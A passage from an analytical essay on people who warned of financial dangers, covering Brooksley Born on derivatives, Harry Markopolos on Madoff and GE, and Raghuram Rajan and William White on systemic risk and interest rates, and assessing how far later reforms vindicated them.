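Five months after she left, the President's Working Group, which now included a new CFTC chairman, published the study her opponents had wanted. The group reported "no compelling evidence" of problems with privately agreed swaps that would justify regulating them under futures law. The House passed a bill based partly on the group's advice by 377 votes to 4, and President Clinton signed the final version, the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, on December 21, 2000.

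The Act removed financial derivatives between institutions or wealthy parties from futures law. It allowed the SEC to pursue fraud in swaps tied to securities, but not to make rules to prevent it. It also dropped some mild safeguards that the Working Group had recommended, such as the condition that standardised swaps go through a regulated clearing house.

The market had been mostly exempt since 1993, and banks that dealt in derivatives still had to meet their own regulators' capital requirements, so the Act removed less regulation than its reputation suggests. Its more serious effect was to prevent the CFTC from adding regulation as the market grew, and the market for credit default swaps grew mostly after 2000.

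### Honours and a seat on the inquiry

Born said nothing publicly about the crisis until March 2009. She then said that a huge market with so little oversight had made the crisis "much deeper and more pervasive than it otherwise would have been", but she did not say that derivatives had started it.

That year she shared the John F. Kennedy Profile in Courage Award with Sheila Bair, the head of the agency that insures bank deposits. The award cited her early warnings, but it is a prize for political courage, so it honoured her stand at least as much as her accuracy. In October the public television series *Frontline* broadcast "The Warning", a documentary about her defeat. Levitt, who had signed the joint objection in 1998, called her one of the most capable public servants he had known and said he "could have made a difference". This was unusually good vindication because Levitt was one of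 the people who had stopped her.

In July 2009 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, appointed Born to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The post was of some importance but carried no power to make rules, and the commission published its conclusions in 2011, the year after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Born never returned to a regulator. Gary Gensler, who had been a Treasury official when the Treasury supported the 2000 Act, became chairman of the CFTC in 2009.

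This is not clearly a case of rejection, because Born turned 68 a few weeks before Lehman Brothers failed and it isn't known whether she wanted another full-time job in government. Still, after she was vindicated, she won a prize, was the subject of a film and got a seat on a panel, while someone else was given the power to write the new derivatives rules.

Born left few later predictions to test. In the *Frontline* film she warned that the gap in regulation would cause further financial disasters "over and over, until we learn from experience". Less than a year later, Congress passed a law to close much of the gap, so nobody can say whether she would have been right without the law.

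### What she asked and what Congress required

Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act deals with swaps. Mondaq's *Fifteen Years After Dodd-Frank, What Do The Data Tell Us* lists the title's main requirements, and nearly all of them address subjects on which the CFTC had invited comment in 1998.

| Subject | What the CFTC asked in 1998 | What Title VII did |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Should swaps be allowed to go through a clearing house? | Made clearing compulsory for certain swaps |
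| Trading | Should firms be allowed to trade swaps on shared platforms? | Required platform or exchange trading for certain cleared swaps |
| Registration | Should dealers register, or at least identify themselves? | Required swap dealers to register |
| Protection against losses | Do dealers need capital requirements at all? | Provided for *margin*, or collateral, on swaps that are not cleared |
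| Selling | Is there a need for rules on sales practices? | Set standards of conduct for dealers |
| Reporting | Should firms in the market file reports? | Required reports of transactions |

As the two columns on the right show, the CFTC had asked whether to permit forms of clearing and trading that its exemption excluded, and Congress made them compulsory. Title VII also gave the CFTC authority over most swaps, which settled the jurisdictional fight of 1998 in the agency's favour. Congress therefore went well beyond anything Born had formally proposed. It is harder to say how far it went beyond what she privately wanted, because her opponents stopped her before she could propose a rule.

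The law's passage does not show that Congress was taking Born's advice. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed in Pittsburgh that standardised derivatives should go through clearing houses, trade on exchanges or electronic platforms where appropriate, and be recorded centrally. Mondaq describes Title VII as the main way the United States carried out that agreement. The Treasury had sent Congress its own draft a month before the summit. The collapse of AIG would probably have led governments to similar rules even if Born had never held office. Her story may have had a more modest influence, by giving supporters of the law a simple way to explain that officials had seen the gap and chosen to leave it open.

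Compulsory clearing began in 2013 with certain interest rate and credit default swaps. Mondaq reports considerable evidence that parts of the law improved market quality, but finds the law's effect on banks' use of swaps much less clear, partly because the rules took effect at different times. Clearing also concentrates risk in the clearing house, as the CFTC pointed out in 1998. No large clearing house has failed since the reform, so that risk remains untested.

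### How far derivatives caused the crisis

How much credit Born deserves depends on how much harm OTC derivatives did. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's finding that they contributed significantly is the most official support for her view, but it is not fully independent of her, because she was one of the six commissioners who endorsed it. The four dissenters had other explanations. Among these derivatives, Hennessey would blame credit derivatives at most. Peter Wallison, in a separate dissent, held that the government's housing policy was the essential cause of the crisis.

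Hennessey's distinction is a problem for Born, because the $28.7 trillion the CFTC had measured did not include the credit default swaps that ruined AIG. But a general rule on reporting or collateral would have covered credit derivatives as they grew, so her warning did not depend on knowing which kind of contract would fail first.

A harder objection is that the rules might not have reached AIG, whose derivatives unit was in London and did some of its business through a French bank. This seems to support the regulators who told Congress in 1998 that American rules would only push the business abroad. But AIG's unit was in London even though the United States had almost no such rules, so light regulation had not kept the business at home. If the CFTC had required reports from AIG's American trading partners, it might still have learned about part of the danger.

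Some of the best evidence for Born comes from Greenspan. In October 2008 he told Congress that he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their shareholders, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy*, he also conceded at the hearing that it had been unwise to push for deregulating products such as credit default swaps. Because he had reason to defend his record, this concession is stronger evidence than praise from her allies. It supports the view that somebody should have regulated credit derivatives, which Hennessey's dissent leaves open, but it does not establish that the wider swaps market caused the crisis.

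The fairest reading is that Born correctly identified a weakness that made the crisis worse.

### Greenspan's obituaries

Greenspan died in June 2026, aged 100, and the coverage shows how people remember Born's warning 28 years later. WTTW News' *Former Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan Dies at 100* (2026) reports that he helped block efforts by Born, "the nation's top commodities regulator", to bring federal oversight to OTC derivatives. *Alan Greenspan, former Fed chairman who helped shape modern US economy* (Almazora, 2026) calls his legacy complex and "still-debated". A critical column in the Los Angeles Times covers LTCM, his faith in self-regulation and his 2008 admission, but it doesn't mention Born, whose warning would have strongly supported its argument.

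Hughes makes her defeat the clearest example of what was wrong with Greenspan's outlook, and he embellishes the story slightly. He writes that the derivatives market had grown from roughly $4.5 trillion to $28 trillion within four years, but the CFTC's figures imply that it was already about $11 trillion at the end of 1994. He also says that Congress "promptly" took away her agency's authority after she resigned, although the Act came eighteen months later. Neither error changes the main point, but both make her warning look more urgent, and her opponents more reckless, than the documents from 1998 to 2000 do.

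## Harry Markopolos: proof of the Madoff fraud, reform of the SEC and a disputed second accusation

Unlike Born, who questioned how the government treated a whole market, Harry Markopolos accused one man, Bernard Madoff. He came to the case by accident. In late 1999 his colleague Frank Casey told him about Madoff, a New York manager with unusually high and steady returns, and their firm, Rampart Investment Management, asked Markopolos to copy the strategy.

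### Shares with a floor and a ceiling

The marketing material described a strategy called a *split-strike conversion*, in which Madoff would buy shares in 30 to 35 large companies, chosen to move with the S&P 100 index. He would sell *call options* on the index, which pay their buyer if the index rises above a set level. The seller earns a fee but gives up large gains. He would also buy *put options*, which pay out if the index falls below a lower level.

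Suppose the shares are worth $100, the calls take effect at $103 and the puts at $97. If the market rises or falls by 10 percent, the investor gains or loses only about $3. But if it falls by 2 percent, neither option pays anything and the investor loses about $2, plus or minus the difference between the fees earned and paid. The strategy limits only large gains and losses, so an investor should still lose money in many of the months when the market falls.

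Markopolos had a one-page marketing sheet of Madoff's monthly returns from 1993 to March 2000, which showed 3 losing months out of 87. The S&P 500 had fallen in 26 of those 87 months, according to his early files, preserved in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001). In August 1998, when the index dropped 14.58 percent, Madoff reported a gain of 0.30 percent.

Rampart had run a similar but real product, and it lost money in bad months. Markopolos also found a publicly traded fund, Gateway, that earned income from options in much the same way. Gateway returned 10.3 percent a year from 1993 to 1999, compared with Madoff's 15.6 percent.

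The *correlation* on the sheet between Madoff's returns and the S&P 500 also looked wrong to Markopolos. It was only 0.06, where 1 would mean that they moved in step and 0 that they were unrelated. He told Congress that he would have expected about 0.5 from someone who owned that many large American shares.

### Counting the options

The check on the number of options needed only public figures. At the close of trading on May 2, 2000, there were 122,731 put contracts on the S&P 100 outstanding at the Chicago Board Options Exchange. Each covered 100 times the index, which stood at 776.75, so all of them together could protect shares worth:

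122,731 × 100 × 776.75 = about $9.5 billion

The same calculation for the 102,745 call contracts gives just under $8 billion. According to the marketing sheet, the options Madoff bought and sold matched the value of his shares. Markopolos thought investors had put $3 billion to $7 billion or more into the strategy. At $3 billion, Madoff would have needed about a third of all the puts in existence, and at $7 billion nearly three-quarters. By March 2001, journalists working on the story believed he had more than $12 billion, which would have required more puts than existed in the whole market the previous May.

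The strength of the check depended on the estimate of Madoff's assets. At the low end of the estimate, Madoff's claimed trading was implausible but not impossible, and Markopolos had to add, from experience, that other traders would have noticed such a big customer and taken advantage of him. The check also left out options agreed privately with banks, though the SEC could easily have closed this gap by asking the banks about them.

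Madoff's own books have since confirmed the result. In January 2026, the trustee recovering money for his victims filed a court exhibit, *Split-Strike Conversion IA Business Options Volume Analysis* (2026), which compares the option trades Madoff claimed with the trades that took place. For May 10, 2000, he claimed 149,082 contracts in a single kind of put, more than all the S&P 100 puts that Markopolos had counted eight days earlier. The whole market traded 5,590 contracts in that put that day. For October 13, he claimed 102,838 contracts in another put, compared with 12 traded in the whole market.

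Markopolos was less certain at the time than he later sounded. In 2009 he testified that within four hours he had proved mathematically that Madoff was a fraud. In the early files he wrote that he had "no hard evidence of fraud, just suspicions", acknowledged that the returns might be real, and asked for an SEC visit. The cautious version is more accurate, because his numbers showed that Madoff was not doing what he claimed without showing what he was doing instead.

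Markopolos suspected either a Ponzi scheme or *front-running*, in which a broker buys shares for himself just before filling customers' orders that will push up the price. Madoff's stockbroking firm handled enough orders to make this possible. Markopolos began to rule out front-running in 2002, when he met 14 French and Swiss private banks and investment firms. They all boasted that Madoff was closed to new investors but would still take their money. A Ponzi scheme always needs new money, but a front-runner would not want it, because it would lower his returns and make him easier to catch.

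### The submissions

| Date | Recipient at the SEC | What he sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Head of enforcement, Boston | An eight-page report and a presentation | Dismissed |
| 2001 | Ed Manion, Boston, for the New York office | The same material, later with five more pages | Dismissed |
| October and November 2005 | Mike Garrity, Boston, then Meaghan Cheung, New York | A much longer report | An investigation that did not find the fraud |
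| June 2007 | Cheung | Papers from funds that invested with Madoff | No action |
| April 2008 | Jonathan Sokobin, head of risk assessment, Washington | The 2005 report again, with an e-mail | No reply |

The dates are a little uncertain. Markopolos testified that he resubmitted the case in October 2001, but he had already e-mailed his files to Manion on March 1. In the 2005 report, which Opalesque quotes, he dated his first approach to May 1999. That must be a mistake, since he had not heard of Madoff's fund by then.

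Markopolos's best-known report, from 2005, ran to 19 single-spaced pages and gave 29 reasons for doubt, according to Institutional Investor's *The Number 29*. In *Madoff, Markopolos and the SEC*, the finance professor Jayanth Varma called it "extremely persuasive", but Varma read it after Madoff's arrest, when the fraud was already known.

The later material contained simpler evidence. In 2007 Markopolos sent Cheung the papers of a fund that promised investors more than three times Madoff's returns by using borrowed money, which he took as a sign that Madoff was short of cash. In the 2008 e-mail, reproduced in his *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* (2009), he described a test that needed no mathematics. An investor had asked Madoff for records of his option trades and compared them with the market's price feed. None matched, and the investor took his money out.

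### Why the SEC did not act

The SEC Office of Inspector General looked for corruption and found no financial or other improper connection that had influenced the work of anyone who examined or investigated Madoff. It blamed inexperience and poor investigation. Markopolos later agreed, telling an audience that the staff were "too dumb to be crooked", according to Fordham News.

The lawyer who got the 2005 case had never investigated a Ponzi scheme. In testimony released by the SEC, she said she knew of no particular reason her superiors had chosen her except that she had time. Markopolos thought only Manion and Garrity had understood him, and both worked in Boston. Garrity told him he would have sent in inspectors the next day if Madoff had been based in New England. But Madoff was in New York, so the case went to an office that had just examined his firm and found no fraud.

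That earlier examination did a lot to discredit later warnings. When the 2005 report arrived, one official replied in an e-mail released by the SEC (2005) that it raised "basically some of the same issues we investigated" and recalled similar allegations from the 1990s. Several independent suspicions should have made the new one more believable, but the SEC treated each inquiry that found nothing as a reason not to look again.

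The inquiries were also narrow. Examiners concentrated on front-running, and the 2005 investigation came to focus largely on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. He registered in 2006, which settled that question. Nobody confirmed with an outside party that his trades had taken place. Madoff told the inspector general that when he gave the SEC his account number at the share depository in 2006, he expected a phone call to expose him.

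SEC examiner Peter Lamore also doubted Markopolos. In *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*, an e-mail between SEC examiners, Lamore (2005) wrote, "The author's motives are to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud". He thought Markopolos was "on a fishing expedition" and knew less about Madoff's business than the examiners did. He admitted that the words "Ponzi scheme" had spooked him, but said he felt much better after reading the analysis.

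Lamore had some grounds for suspicion. Markopolos had written in his early files that he deserved any reward. He had also offered to go undercover with an SEC team if he were given a new identity, a disguise and "proper compensation", which probably made him seem less like a sober analyst. In November 2005 he told Cheung that he had added wording in case front-running qualified him for a bounty.

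But the SEC could then pay bounties only in insider-trading cases, and Markopolos thought front-running was a less likely explanation than a Ponzi scheme, for which he would get nothing. He pointed this out in the 2005 report, in a passage that Skinner (2008) reprints, and said he was turning Madoff in because it was the right thing to do. His motives didn't matter much in any case, because anybody could have checked his claim by counting the options instead of relying on his word.

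### Vindication

Markopolos harshly criticized the SEC in testimony to a House committee on February 4, 2009. He compared its 3,500 employees to chickens sent to catch foxes, said they would struggle to find first base at Boston's baseball stadium, and suggested that Congress consider giving the agency's budget to state regulators in New York and Massachusetts. On September 10, he commented on the inspector general's report before the Senate Banking Committee (Markopolos 2009, *Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE*). His book, *No One Would Listen*, came out in 2010, and a documentary film followed in 2011. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy later gave him a chapter in *Warnings*, their book about people who foresaw disasters.

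About half of his House testimony was a plan for rebuilding the SEC. He wanted it to test recruits on their knowledge of finance, hire experienced people from the industry, pay bonuses out of fines and subscribe to the trade press. (He believed that SEC staff had never seen the two sceptical articles about Madoff in 2001, because the agency didn't pay for subscriptions.)

The inspector general's office later published 37 recommendations for the SEC's examiners, some of them close to what Markopolos had asked for. According to the SEC, the recommendations included access to industry publications, a system for collecting tips and complaints, and a deadline for assessing them. These dealt directly with what had gone wrong, but Markopolos can't claim all the credit, since anyone who read the Madoff files would have thought of most of them.

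### Paying for tips

His best-known proposal was an Office of the Whistleblower. He wanted the SEC to log every tip, pass credible ones to people able to investigate them, and report to Congress each year on what it had done. He also wanted rewards for reporting any kind of securities violation, and wanted them to be compulsory because the SEC could refuse to pay its existing bounties without giving a reason.

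Congress adopted nearly all of this in the Dodd-Frank Act. A person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information can claim an award if the information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The award must be 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The SEC pays awards from a separate fund of money collected from wrongdoers, and they do not reduce victims' compensation.

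The law also lets informants sue for reinstatement and back pay if their employers retaliate, and stay anonymous if a lawyer represents them (Project On Government Oversight, 2011). Markopolos had left his own reports unsigned because he was afraid that Madoff might have him killed.

In the two decades before the reform, the SEC paid about $160,000 in bounties to five people. By the end of September 2024, it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people under the new programme.

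Markopolos did not invent the idea of paying whistleblowers, and he never claimed to have done so. He told Congress to copy the tax authority's programme, which had paid informants 15 to 30 percent since 2006, and the False Claims Act, which rewards people who report fraud against the government. Still, lawyers often tell the story of the SEC's whistleblower programme as if he caused it. A law review note on the programme, *The New Financial Incentives and Expanded Anti-Retaliation Protections for Whistleblowers*, begins with Madoff's arrest and introduces Markopolos in its second paragraph.

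Markopolos was not the only person who helped to design the SEC's whistleblower programme. Finch McCranie, a law firm that represented whistleblowers, says in *New SEC Whistleblower Program Approved by Senate in Financial Reform Bill* that Senate staff asked it what a good programme would need. The firm recommended an enforceable right to a reward, and the Senate's version, which became law, contained one. Finch McCranie had an interest in taking credit, as firms like it earn their fees from such awards.

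Markopolos probably did more for this law than Born did for the rules on swaps. The G20 pressed for derivatives reform, but there was no comparable international pressure to pay SEC informants. Markopolos had asked for the programme's main features 17 months before it became law, and he gave its supporters an example that everyone understood.

It is a slightly odd example, though. Markopolos told Congress that he might have been the only person to report Madoff, and that others had kept quiet partly because they had no office to go to. Kotz's count of six substantive complaints shows that other people did report him. The SEC had enough tips but failed to understand them, and rewards bring in more tips without making anyone better at reading them. The programme has been most useful in cases unlike his, where an employee knows something that outsiders can't work out from public figures.

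The approach still has support. The House Ways and Means Committee voted unanimously to strengthen the tax authority's version, and in March 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported that whistleblowers help agencies recover money, according to the National Law Review's *Government Agencies Report Whistleblowers Increase Efficiency and Deter Fraud* (2026).

### General Electric

On August 15, 2019, Markopolos published a report of about 170 pages called *General Electric, a Bigger Fraud Than Enron*. Enron was an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Markopolos accused General Electric (GE) of concealing $38 billion in losses, more than 40 percent of its stock market value.

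Most of the alleged hole was in *long-term care insurance*, which pays for nursing homes and help at home. GE had taken on this risk from other insurers, and policyholders were living longer and claiming more than expected. GE had admitted the problem in January 2018, when it announced a $6.2 billion charge and a plan to set aside $15 billion over seven years. Markopolos studied the accounts of the insurers whose policies GE had backed, and argued that GE needed another $18.5 billion in cash immediately and would face a further $10.5 billion charge under new accounting rules. He added about $9 billion for a loss he said GE was hiding on its stake in the oil services company Baker Hughes.

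This time Markopolos was being paid. He had shown the report in advance to a hedge fund that he did not name, and the fund had shorted GE, so it would profit if the shares fell and he would receive a share of the profits. The arrangement was legal and he disclosed it, but it gave him a direct interest in frightening investors that day, whether or not his accusation proved right.

GE's shares fell 11.3 percent, their worst day since April 2008. The company called the claims meritless. Its chief executive, Larry Culp, called the report "market manipulation – pure and simple" and complained that Markopolos had never contacted the company to check his facts. Culp also bought almost $2 million of GE shares himself. The share price recovered most of the loss the next day.

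In December 2020 GE agreed, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, to pay $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors. The SEC found that between 2015 and 2017 GE had repeatedly lowered its estimates of future insurance claims and had not told investors about the growing risk that costs would rise. It also found that GE had not explained that about a quarter of its power division's profits in 2016, and nearly half in the first nine months of 2017, came from reducing its earlier cost estimates.

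The settlement supports Markopolos's general point that GE had not been candid about its insurance business, but not his main accusation. The SEC did not find a $38 billion hole, make GE restate its accounts or charge it over Baker Hughes. The misconduct it described took place before GE's January 2018 announcement, and the SEC was already investigating by then, 19 months before Markopolos published.

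Later events have mostly counted against his accusation too. GE did book a loss of more than $8 billion on Baker Hughes that autumn, when it sold part of its stake, but it had already warned investors to expect a loss of roughly that size if it sold. Its annual test of the insurance reserves led to a charge of about $1 billion, far less than $18.5 billion. GE survived and split into three companies, and by 2025 its aircraft engine business alone was worth several times what all of GE had been worth when he published. Insurance claims of this kind take decades to arrive, so the reserves could still prove too small, but an urgent need for $18.5 billion in 2019 would have become apparent by now.

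The two accusations called for different kinds of evidence. An outsider could establish in half an hour that the options Madoff would have needed for his hedging didn't exist. GE's liability depended on how long thousands of people would live and how much care they would need, and competent actuaries can disagree about that by billions of dollars. Markopolos was as sure of the second accusation as of the first, and the title of his GE report expressed that certainty.

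### His standing since

Markopolos has had plenty of attention, and the press still introduces him as the man who exposed Madoff, although the fraud came to light because of the flood of withdrawals in 2008. He has received no honour comparable to Born's award. He has held no public office, and the SEC seems unlikely to appoint him after he told Congress to clear out its senior staff. He had more success than Born or Roubini in getting his remedy adopted.

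Trust in his later warnings is more complicated. Between Madoff and GE, he helped bring cases accusing two large banks, State Street and BNY Mellon, of overcharging pension funds for currency exchange. State prosecutors took up the accusations, and each bank eventually paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle. The cases show that he could be right a second time, and fame does not fully explain their success, because he had started work on State Street before Madoff confessed.

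In the GE case, investors clearly reacted to Markopolos's name. Thousands sold within hours of the release of a report they can hardly have had time to read. Anyone who sold at that Thursday's closing price missed a rise of nearly 10 percent the next day.

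## Raghuram Rajan, William White and Paul Moore: warnings from inside institutions

Raghuram Rajan, William White and Paul Moore held senior posts, and looking for dangers was part of their work. This made them harder to dismiss than Markopolos, whom SEC staff could treat as an outsider hoping for a reward. The people they warned rejected what they said anyway. Rajan later ran a central bank and White chaired an international committee, but Moore did not regain a career in banking.

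### Rajan's argument about pay

Every August the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City gathers central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The 2005 meeting was about Greenspan's record, since he was about to retire, and Rajan was there to describe how finance had changed during Greenspan's tenure. According to Wallace's *Finder of Financial Fault Lines* (2015), Rajan had expected to report that bigger financial markets had made banks safer, but the figures his staff collected suggested the opposite.

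Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, traced the danger to how financiers were paid. In the 1950s and 1960s, bank managers drew largely fixed salaries. They gained little if a gamble succeeded, and a failed one could cause a bank run. By 2005, much of the public's saving went through mutual funds, hedge funds and other investment firms. Their managers' pay rose more after good returns than it fell after bad ones, partly because investors rush into successful funds but are slow to leave poor ones. Investors also judged managers against one another.

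Such pay rewards a manager for taking a *tail risk*, which is a small chance of a very large loss, and hiding it. Rajan's example was a manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default. Suppose the fee is $2 a year for every $100 guaranteed, and each year there is a 1 in 40 chance of having to pay the full $100. The guarantee costs the fund $2.50 a year on average, which is more than the fee. But there is about a 78 percent chance (0.975¹⁰) of going ten years without a default, and until one happens the manager appears to earn $2 a year at no risk.

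Comparison with rivals also encourages *herding*, because a manager who buys what everyone else is buying cannot do much worse than they do. Rajan argued that the two habits reinforce each other in a boom. Managers are comfortable accepting the small risk that prices will suddenly fall because their competitors have accepted it too. Low interest rates make this worse by pushing managers to look for higher returns elsewhere.

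Rajan disputed the common view that banks had become safer because they could sell their mortgages to investors. He pointed out that they usually kept the first losses on the loans they sold, then used the space on their books for more complicated business. He showed that banks' *distance to default*, a measure of how big a shock would make them insolvent, had stayed the same or fallen in several rich countries. Meanwhile, the market for credit default swaps had grown from about 5 percent of private bank credit in 2001 to more than 30 percent in 2004.

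Rajan worried most about what banks would do in a panic. In 1998, frightened investors stopped buying companies' short-term debt and put their money in banks, which lent it to the companies. By 2005, banks needed to trade constantly to offset their own risks. If markets dried up, investors might no longer see banks as a refuge and would have nowhere safe to put their money.

Rajan concluded that these changes might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". He suggested that fund managers keep perhaps 10 percent of their pay invested in their own funds until a year after they left. In the full paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), he explained why he did not simply ask for more disclosure, which he thought would be less useful when a firm's positions were complex and kept changing.

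### Summers and Kohn reply

According to Wallace, Lawrence Summers called Rajan's premise "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided". Outlook India's *A Pre-Fab Earthquake* quotes him as saying "slightly lead-eyed", which is probably a transcriber's mishearing of "Luddite". Summers had helped to stop Born in 1998 and was advising President Obama by 2009.

Summers also made an argument that people quote much less often, comparing finance with transport (Kansas City Fed, *General Discussion*, 2005). People once got about under their own power, and later came to depend on trains, planes and a few big airports. They became complacent about safety and the worst accidents got bigger, but almost everyone would call the change an improvement. So he accepted that a modern financial system could have worse disasters and still be better overall. Rajan had said much the same about the benefits. The comparison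 supports Rajan more than Summers seems to have noticed, because air travel became safe under strict regulation.

Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, gave the more careful reply in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He separated the risk that individual investors take from the risk to the whole system, and said that the first could rise without the second. His best evidence was that banks had kept lending between 2001 and 2003, even though share prices had fallen unusually far and many borrowers had defaulted. He added that Japan, which had stayed with old-fashioned banking, had suffered the worst financial trouble of any industrial country in the previous fifteen years. On pay, he expected employers to stop their managers from taking foolish risks, because the employers' own reputations were at stake. He also doubted that rules on pay would work, because when Congress changed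 the tax treatment of executives' pay in 1993, companies responded by handing out more share options.

Rajan had anticipated the point about 2001 in his talk, where he asked whether past shocks had been "in the right places" to test the system, because a fall in share prices may do less harm than losses on loans. Kohn's reply did not really address this. Rajan turned out to be right, as the losses of 2007 were on loans and the banks bore them. AIG had been selling guarantees much like the ones in Rajan's example.

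Rajan did not forecast the crisis itself, though. His talk gave no date and did not single out housing, and in the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009) he said he had thought a crisis possible but "never thought that we'd come to the current pass". His warning is hard to judge as a forecast, because a small probability is compatible with either outcome. He deserves credit for describing the mechanism two years early, in enough detail for others to check.

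Leonard (2009) noted in *Yet another doomsayer gets his day in the sun* that he had found Rajan's paper persuasive in April 2006. So the paper had readers, but the people who ran financial policy weren't convinced.

Some regulators later adopted something like Rajan's remedy. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, told banks to hold back 40 to 60 percent of senior staff's bonuses for at least three years, and the European Union put similar rules into law. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act told regulators to restrict pay that encouraged excessive risk, but more than a decade later they had not finished the rule. As with Born and swaps, the resemblance is weak evidence that Rajan influenced the rules.

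### One term as governor

Rajan went back to the University of Chicago at the end of 2006. In 2008 he chaired an Indian government committee on financial reform and began advising the prime minister, Manmohan Singh, who was also an economist. Rajan's book on the causes of the crisis, *Fault Lines*, won the *Financial Times* and Goldman Sachs prize for the best business book of 2010. Singh brought him to Delhi as chief economic adviser in 2012, and in September 2013 Rajan became governor of the Reserve Bank of India.

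India's currency was falling and inflation was high when Rajan arrived. Wallace reports that Rajan quickly steadied the rupee, cut inflation sharply and built up the country's foreign currency reserves, and that local newspapers called him a "rock star". Falling oil prices helped lower inflation from 2014. In 2015 he and the government agreed on a formal inflation target, which his committee had recommended seven years earlier. He also made Indian banks admit how many of their loans had gone bad, in line with what he had said about banks since his doctoral thesis.

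Singh's party had lost power by then. Subramanian Swamy, a politician in the new ruling party, campaigned for Rajan's removal, complaining that his interest rates were hurting small businesses and questioning whether he was truly Indian at heart. In June 2016 Rajan told his staff that he would return to academic life when his three-year term ended in September. He said he had been willing to stay and finish the work on inflation and bad loans, but had decided to leave after consulting the government. His three predecessors had each served about five years or longer. The public argument was not about whether he had been right in 2005, and having been right did not protect him.

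In office, Rajan kept warning that the very low interest rates set by rich countries' central banks were sending large amounts of money into poorer countries, and that it would rush out again when rates rose. In 2014 he complained that "international monetary cooperation has broken down" and asked those central banks to take account of the damage abroad. He also said that easy money was inflating asset prices and encouraging bad investments, according to INTHEBLACK, an Australian accountants' magazine. The Federal Reserve's legal duties concern the American economy, and there is little sign that it changed course in response. But as governor, Rajan could act on his own warnings by building up India's reserves to prepare for the money leaving, an option that neither Roubini nor Born had.

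He was still warning of problems after he left, for instance in Finanz und Wirtschaft's *The Fundamental Problems Of The Financial Crisis Are Still With Us*, which introduces him with the story of Jackson Hole.

### White and the case for raising rates in a boom

White spent 22 years at the Bank of Canada, rising to deputy governor, before he joined the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in 1994. He ran its economics department from 1995 until June 2008, according to INET's *William White*. The BIS does not set any country's interest rates, so he could only try to persuade those who did. He was criticising Greenspan's low rates as early as 1996, according to Der Spiegel's *Inequality, Market Chaos and Angry Voters* (2016).

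He and his colleague Claudio Borio took their case to Jackson Hole two years before Rajan. Borio and White (2003), in *Whither Monetary and Financial Stability?*, began by giving central bankers credit for beating inflation, the "great villain" of the post-war decades. They then argued that this success could hide a different danger:

1. A central bank that aims at low inflation raises interest rates when the prices of goods and services rise too fast.
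2. Those prices can stay steady through a boom, because imports are cheap or because people trust the central bank to keep inflation down. Interest rates then stay low as well.
3. Banks lend more. The extra lending pushes up the prices of houses and shares, which people can then use as security for further loans.
4. When asset prices finally fall, borrowers and lenders get into trouble together, and the economy suffers far more than it would in an ordinary recession.

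A central bank should therefore sometimes raise rates when credit and asset prices are both growing unusually fast, even if inflation is on target. Economists call this *leaning against the wind*. It slows growth slightly now to reduce the chance of a crisis later. Borio and White also wanted banks to build up more capital in good times.

Greenspan had given the standard reply at the same conference a year earlier. He said that it was very hard to identify a bubble until it had burst, and that a rate rise big enough to burst one would seriously harm the economy. He concluded that the central bank should wait and deal with the consequences. Rajan told the Minneapolis Fed that this doctrine was itself harmful, because banks learned that the Federal Reserve would rescue them if they all made the same mistake at once.

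The BIS economists had a reasonable answer to the first part of Greenspan's argument. A central bank doesn't need to be certain that prices are wrong, because it can watch whether credit and asset prices have risen far above their trend. That test is no vaguer than the inflation forecasts it already acts on.

The crash showed that White was right about the danger, but not that his remedy of higher interest rates would have worked. Turner (2017), in *Did Central Banks Cause the Last Financial Crisis?*, argued from recent history that raising rates beyond what the wider economy needs is the wrong way to protect the financial system. The Federal Reserve did raise its main rate from 1 percent to 5.25 percent between 2004 and 2006, and lenders made many of the worst mortgages during those years. White's supporters can reply that the increases came too late and were too predictable.

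### Whether central banks listened later

White had already retired when *The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear* (Balzli and Schiessl, 2009) made him famous outside his profession. From October 2009 until 2018 he chaired the Economic and Development Review Committee at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The committee examines each member's economic policies and makes recommendations that governments are free to ignore. The post was respectable, but he had had more power as a deputy governor in the 1980s and 1990s.

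He kept issuing warnings. In 2010 he thought that credit bubbles might be forming in emerging economies and called the moment "particularly dangerous". The title of a 2012 piece on his website, *Ultra Easy Money Today, Hard Times tomorrow*, sums up its argument. In 2013 he told a newspaper that the situation looked like 2007 "but even worse", because total debt in rich countries had grown by 30 percent as a share of GDP.

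Central banks accepted half of what the BIS had recommended. After the crisis, many countries adopted *macroprudential* rules, which aim to protect the whole financial system rather than individual banks, for example by making banks hold more capital during a boom. In *Revisiting Three Intellectual Pillars of Monetary Policy*, Borio welcomed this but thought the rethinking had not gone far enough. On interest rates, central banks did almost the opposite of what White wanted. In its 2015 survey, *Another year of monetary policy accommodation*, the BIS was still complaining that very low rates had persisted while financial imbalances grew.

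Sweden came closest to following the advice. Its central bank raised rates in 2010 and 2011, partly out of concern about household debt. Inflation then fell well below target, and by 2015 the bank had cut its main rate below zero, which gave other central banks little reason to copy it.

They may have been wise not to listen. *New Monetary Policy Revolution* (2021), which compares the views of the IMF and the BIS, concludes that the "Jeremiahs" were wrong to predict that easy money would fail to reduce unemployment and would end in financial ruin. It was published shortly before inflation surged and central banks had to raise rates quickly. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed, largely because of losses on bonds it had bought when rates were very low. White could fairly call that an example of the danger he had described. But no crisis on the scale of 2008 followed his warnings of 2010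 to 2013, and a country that had tightened monetary policy when he first raised concerns would have given up years of jobs and growth.

### Moore and HBOS

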